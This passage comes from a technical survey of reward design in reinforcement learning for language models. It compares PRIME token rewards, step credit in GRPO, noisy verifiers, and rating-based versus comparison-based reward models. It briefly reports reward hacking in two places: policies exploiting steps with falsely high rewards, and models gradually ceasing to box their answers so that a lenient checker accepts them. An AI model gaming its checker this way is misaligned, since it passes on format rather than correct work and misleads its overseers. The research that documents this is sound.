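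It is less clear that the gain comes from better credit assignment. PRIME does not divide up the verdict. It adds a learned score r(y) for the whole response, which might distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. One of Cui and colleagues' own experiments bears on this. They also used the log-ratio model only as a baseline, subtracting the sum of the rewards before each token from the verdict:

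baseline version: verdict − q before the token,
PRIME version: verdict + r(y) − q before the token.

PRIME did much better, but the two formulas differ only by r(y), which is the same for every token, so the improvement came from adding a uniform score. The differences between tokens may still help once that score is present. A run that gave every token the verdict plus r(y) would test this.

Updating the log-ratio model during training was also important. When Cui and colleagues trained it in advance and then froze it, its accuracy fell as the policy changed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related danger, that summing imperfect step rewards also sums their errors and lets the policy exploit steps with falsely high rewards.

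PRIME's best-known result, that its final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, provides little evidence about token rewards. Both models started from the same base, but Hugging Face's *Eurus 2 7B PRIME* page shows that their training recipes differed in almost everything else.

| | PRIME's model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for supervised training | 230,000 | 2.5 million |
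| Reward model | 7 billion parameters, no separate data | 72 billion parameters, 618,000 examples |
| Reinforcement learning | 150,000 prompts, 4 responses each | 66,000 prompts, 32 responses each |

### Step credit at equal cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, ran a much more tightly controlled comparison, with 1,668 training runs on six small models and most hypotheses fixed in advance. They cut each solution to a math problem at five points and had the model finish it several times from each cut. They credited each segment between cuts with the change in the share of correct completions from its start to its end, and added this credit to GRPO's usual advantage.

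With four endings per cut, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the extra endings used 91% of all generated tokens, so the same number of tokens was enough for 50 updates instead of 584. The table gives the difference from ordinary GRPO in percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Both methods stop after | Four endings per cut | One ending per cut |
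|---|---|---|
| The same number of generated tokens | −14.9 | −6.8 |
| The time step credit needs to use those tokens | −7.8 | −2.2 |
| The time ordinary GRPO needs to use them (separate study) | −3.3 | −1.1 |

Only the last figure, −1.1, could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues also tried a predictor of success that takes little compute and needs no extra endings. With the same number of tokens, one version scored slightly below ordinary GRPO and the other slightly above, both within a point. With the same training time, both versions scored below GRPO.

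These models had at most 4 billion parameters and wrote at most 768 tokens per solution, so step credit could still help in longer tasks. The study also does not refute PRIME's result. A log-ratio reward did no better than random in its check of update directions, but that ratio was computed from the policy's own probabilities, not from a reward model trained on outcomes.

A badly tuned baseline can produce a gain as large as those many papers report. In one of Singh and colleagues' studies, doubling the learning rate alone raised ordinary GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a much larger gain from step credit, 12.9% over GRPO, with responses nearly a third shorter. A difference in learning rate alone is unlikely to explain that result.

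Shuffling the credit among a response's tokens directly tests whether the position of the credit matters. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) applies this test to responses that receive several rewards, such as one for correct formatting. Its method uses token weights to assign part of each reward's advantage to the tokens that affect that reward, and shuffling the weights removed the gain. Position is easy to exploit here because a formatting reward depends on a few recognizable tokens.

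*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained agents over many turns and found that concentrating credit on particular turns lowered their scores. Agents averaged 0.522 before training, 0.484 after training with a pass-or-fail reward, and 0.563 with a graded score spread evenly over the turns. Concentrating the graded score on particular turns gave 0.510, and shuffling it gave 0.513. A score with only three levels did almost as well as the full one, at 0.560. The gain came from using a return label that distinguished between failed attempts, not from finding the decisive turn.

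### Checkers that make mistakes

*VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to exploit only if the checker is trustworthy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an unreliable checker by two rates, how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. Suppose these rates are 10% and 20%, and accepted answers are labeled 1 and rejected ones 0. Wrong answers then have an average label of 0.1 and correct ones 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but correct answers still have the higher average. Subtracting 0.1 from each label and dividing by 0.7 would restore the averages to 0 and 1.

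Reward errors can affect individual updates more than they affect the averages. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, GRPO should learn nothing from them. But with a 10% rate of false passes, there is a 57% chance that at least one is marked correct. A single false pass receives an advantage of 2.65, more than either of the two passes in the earlier example, and every token in that response becomes more likely. Over many prompts, such errors cancel if they are random, but they still add noise to training.

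Cai and colleagues added two corrections for the checker's error rates to GRPO training. Both improved reasoning, whether the errors were artificial or came from real checkers, and the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise. Cai and colleagues also used an appeals procedure to estimate during training how often the checker rejects correct answers.

Errors that depend on how a response is written don't average out. Singh and colleagues' default checker looked for the answer in a marked box but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. During training, models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter checker prevented this without lowering accuracy.

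### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

The most direct test of the two labels for language models used scores for whole responses rather than steps. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added human comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings of the same responses, which let researchers train one reward model by regression on the ratings and another with the Bradley–Terry formula on the comparisons. A model that combined both approaches scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024.

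*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that earlier work found that the two approaches performed about equally well for models with around 70 billion parameters. It repeated the comparison on the same data with many base models, and regression on ratings performed much better.

Some of the ratings' advantage over comparisons may come from the missing ties. The dataset leaves out pairs of responses that the annotators could not tell apart, but it still includes ratings of those responses. A tie is useful evidence that two returns are close. The result still shows that ratings can beat comparisons as people collect them in practice.

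The choice of pairs may also matter. Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, which leaves an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses to share a prompt. It proves that, under certain assumptions, pairs from different prompts differ more in quality on average and so produce more reliable labels. Such pairs would also put rewards for different prompts on a common scale, provided that people can sensibly compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and a piece of tax advice.
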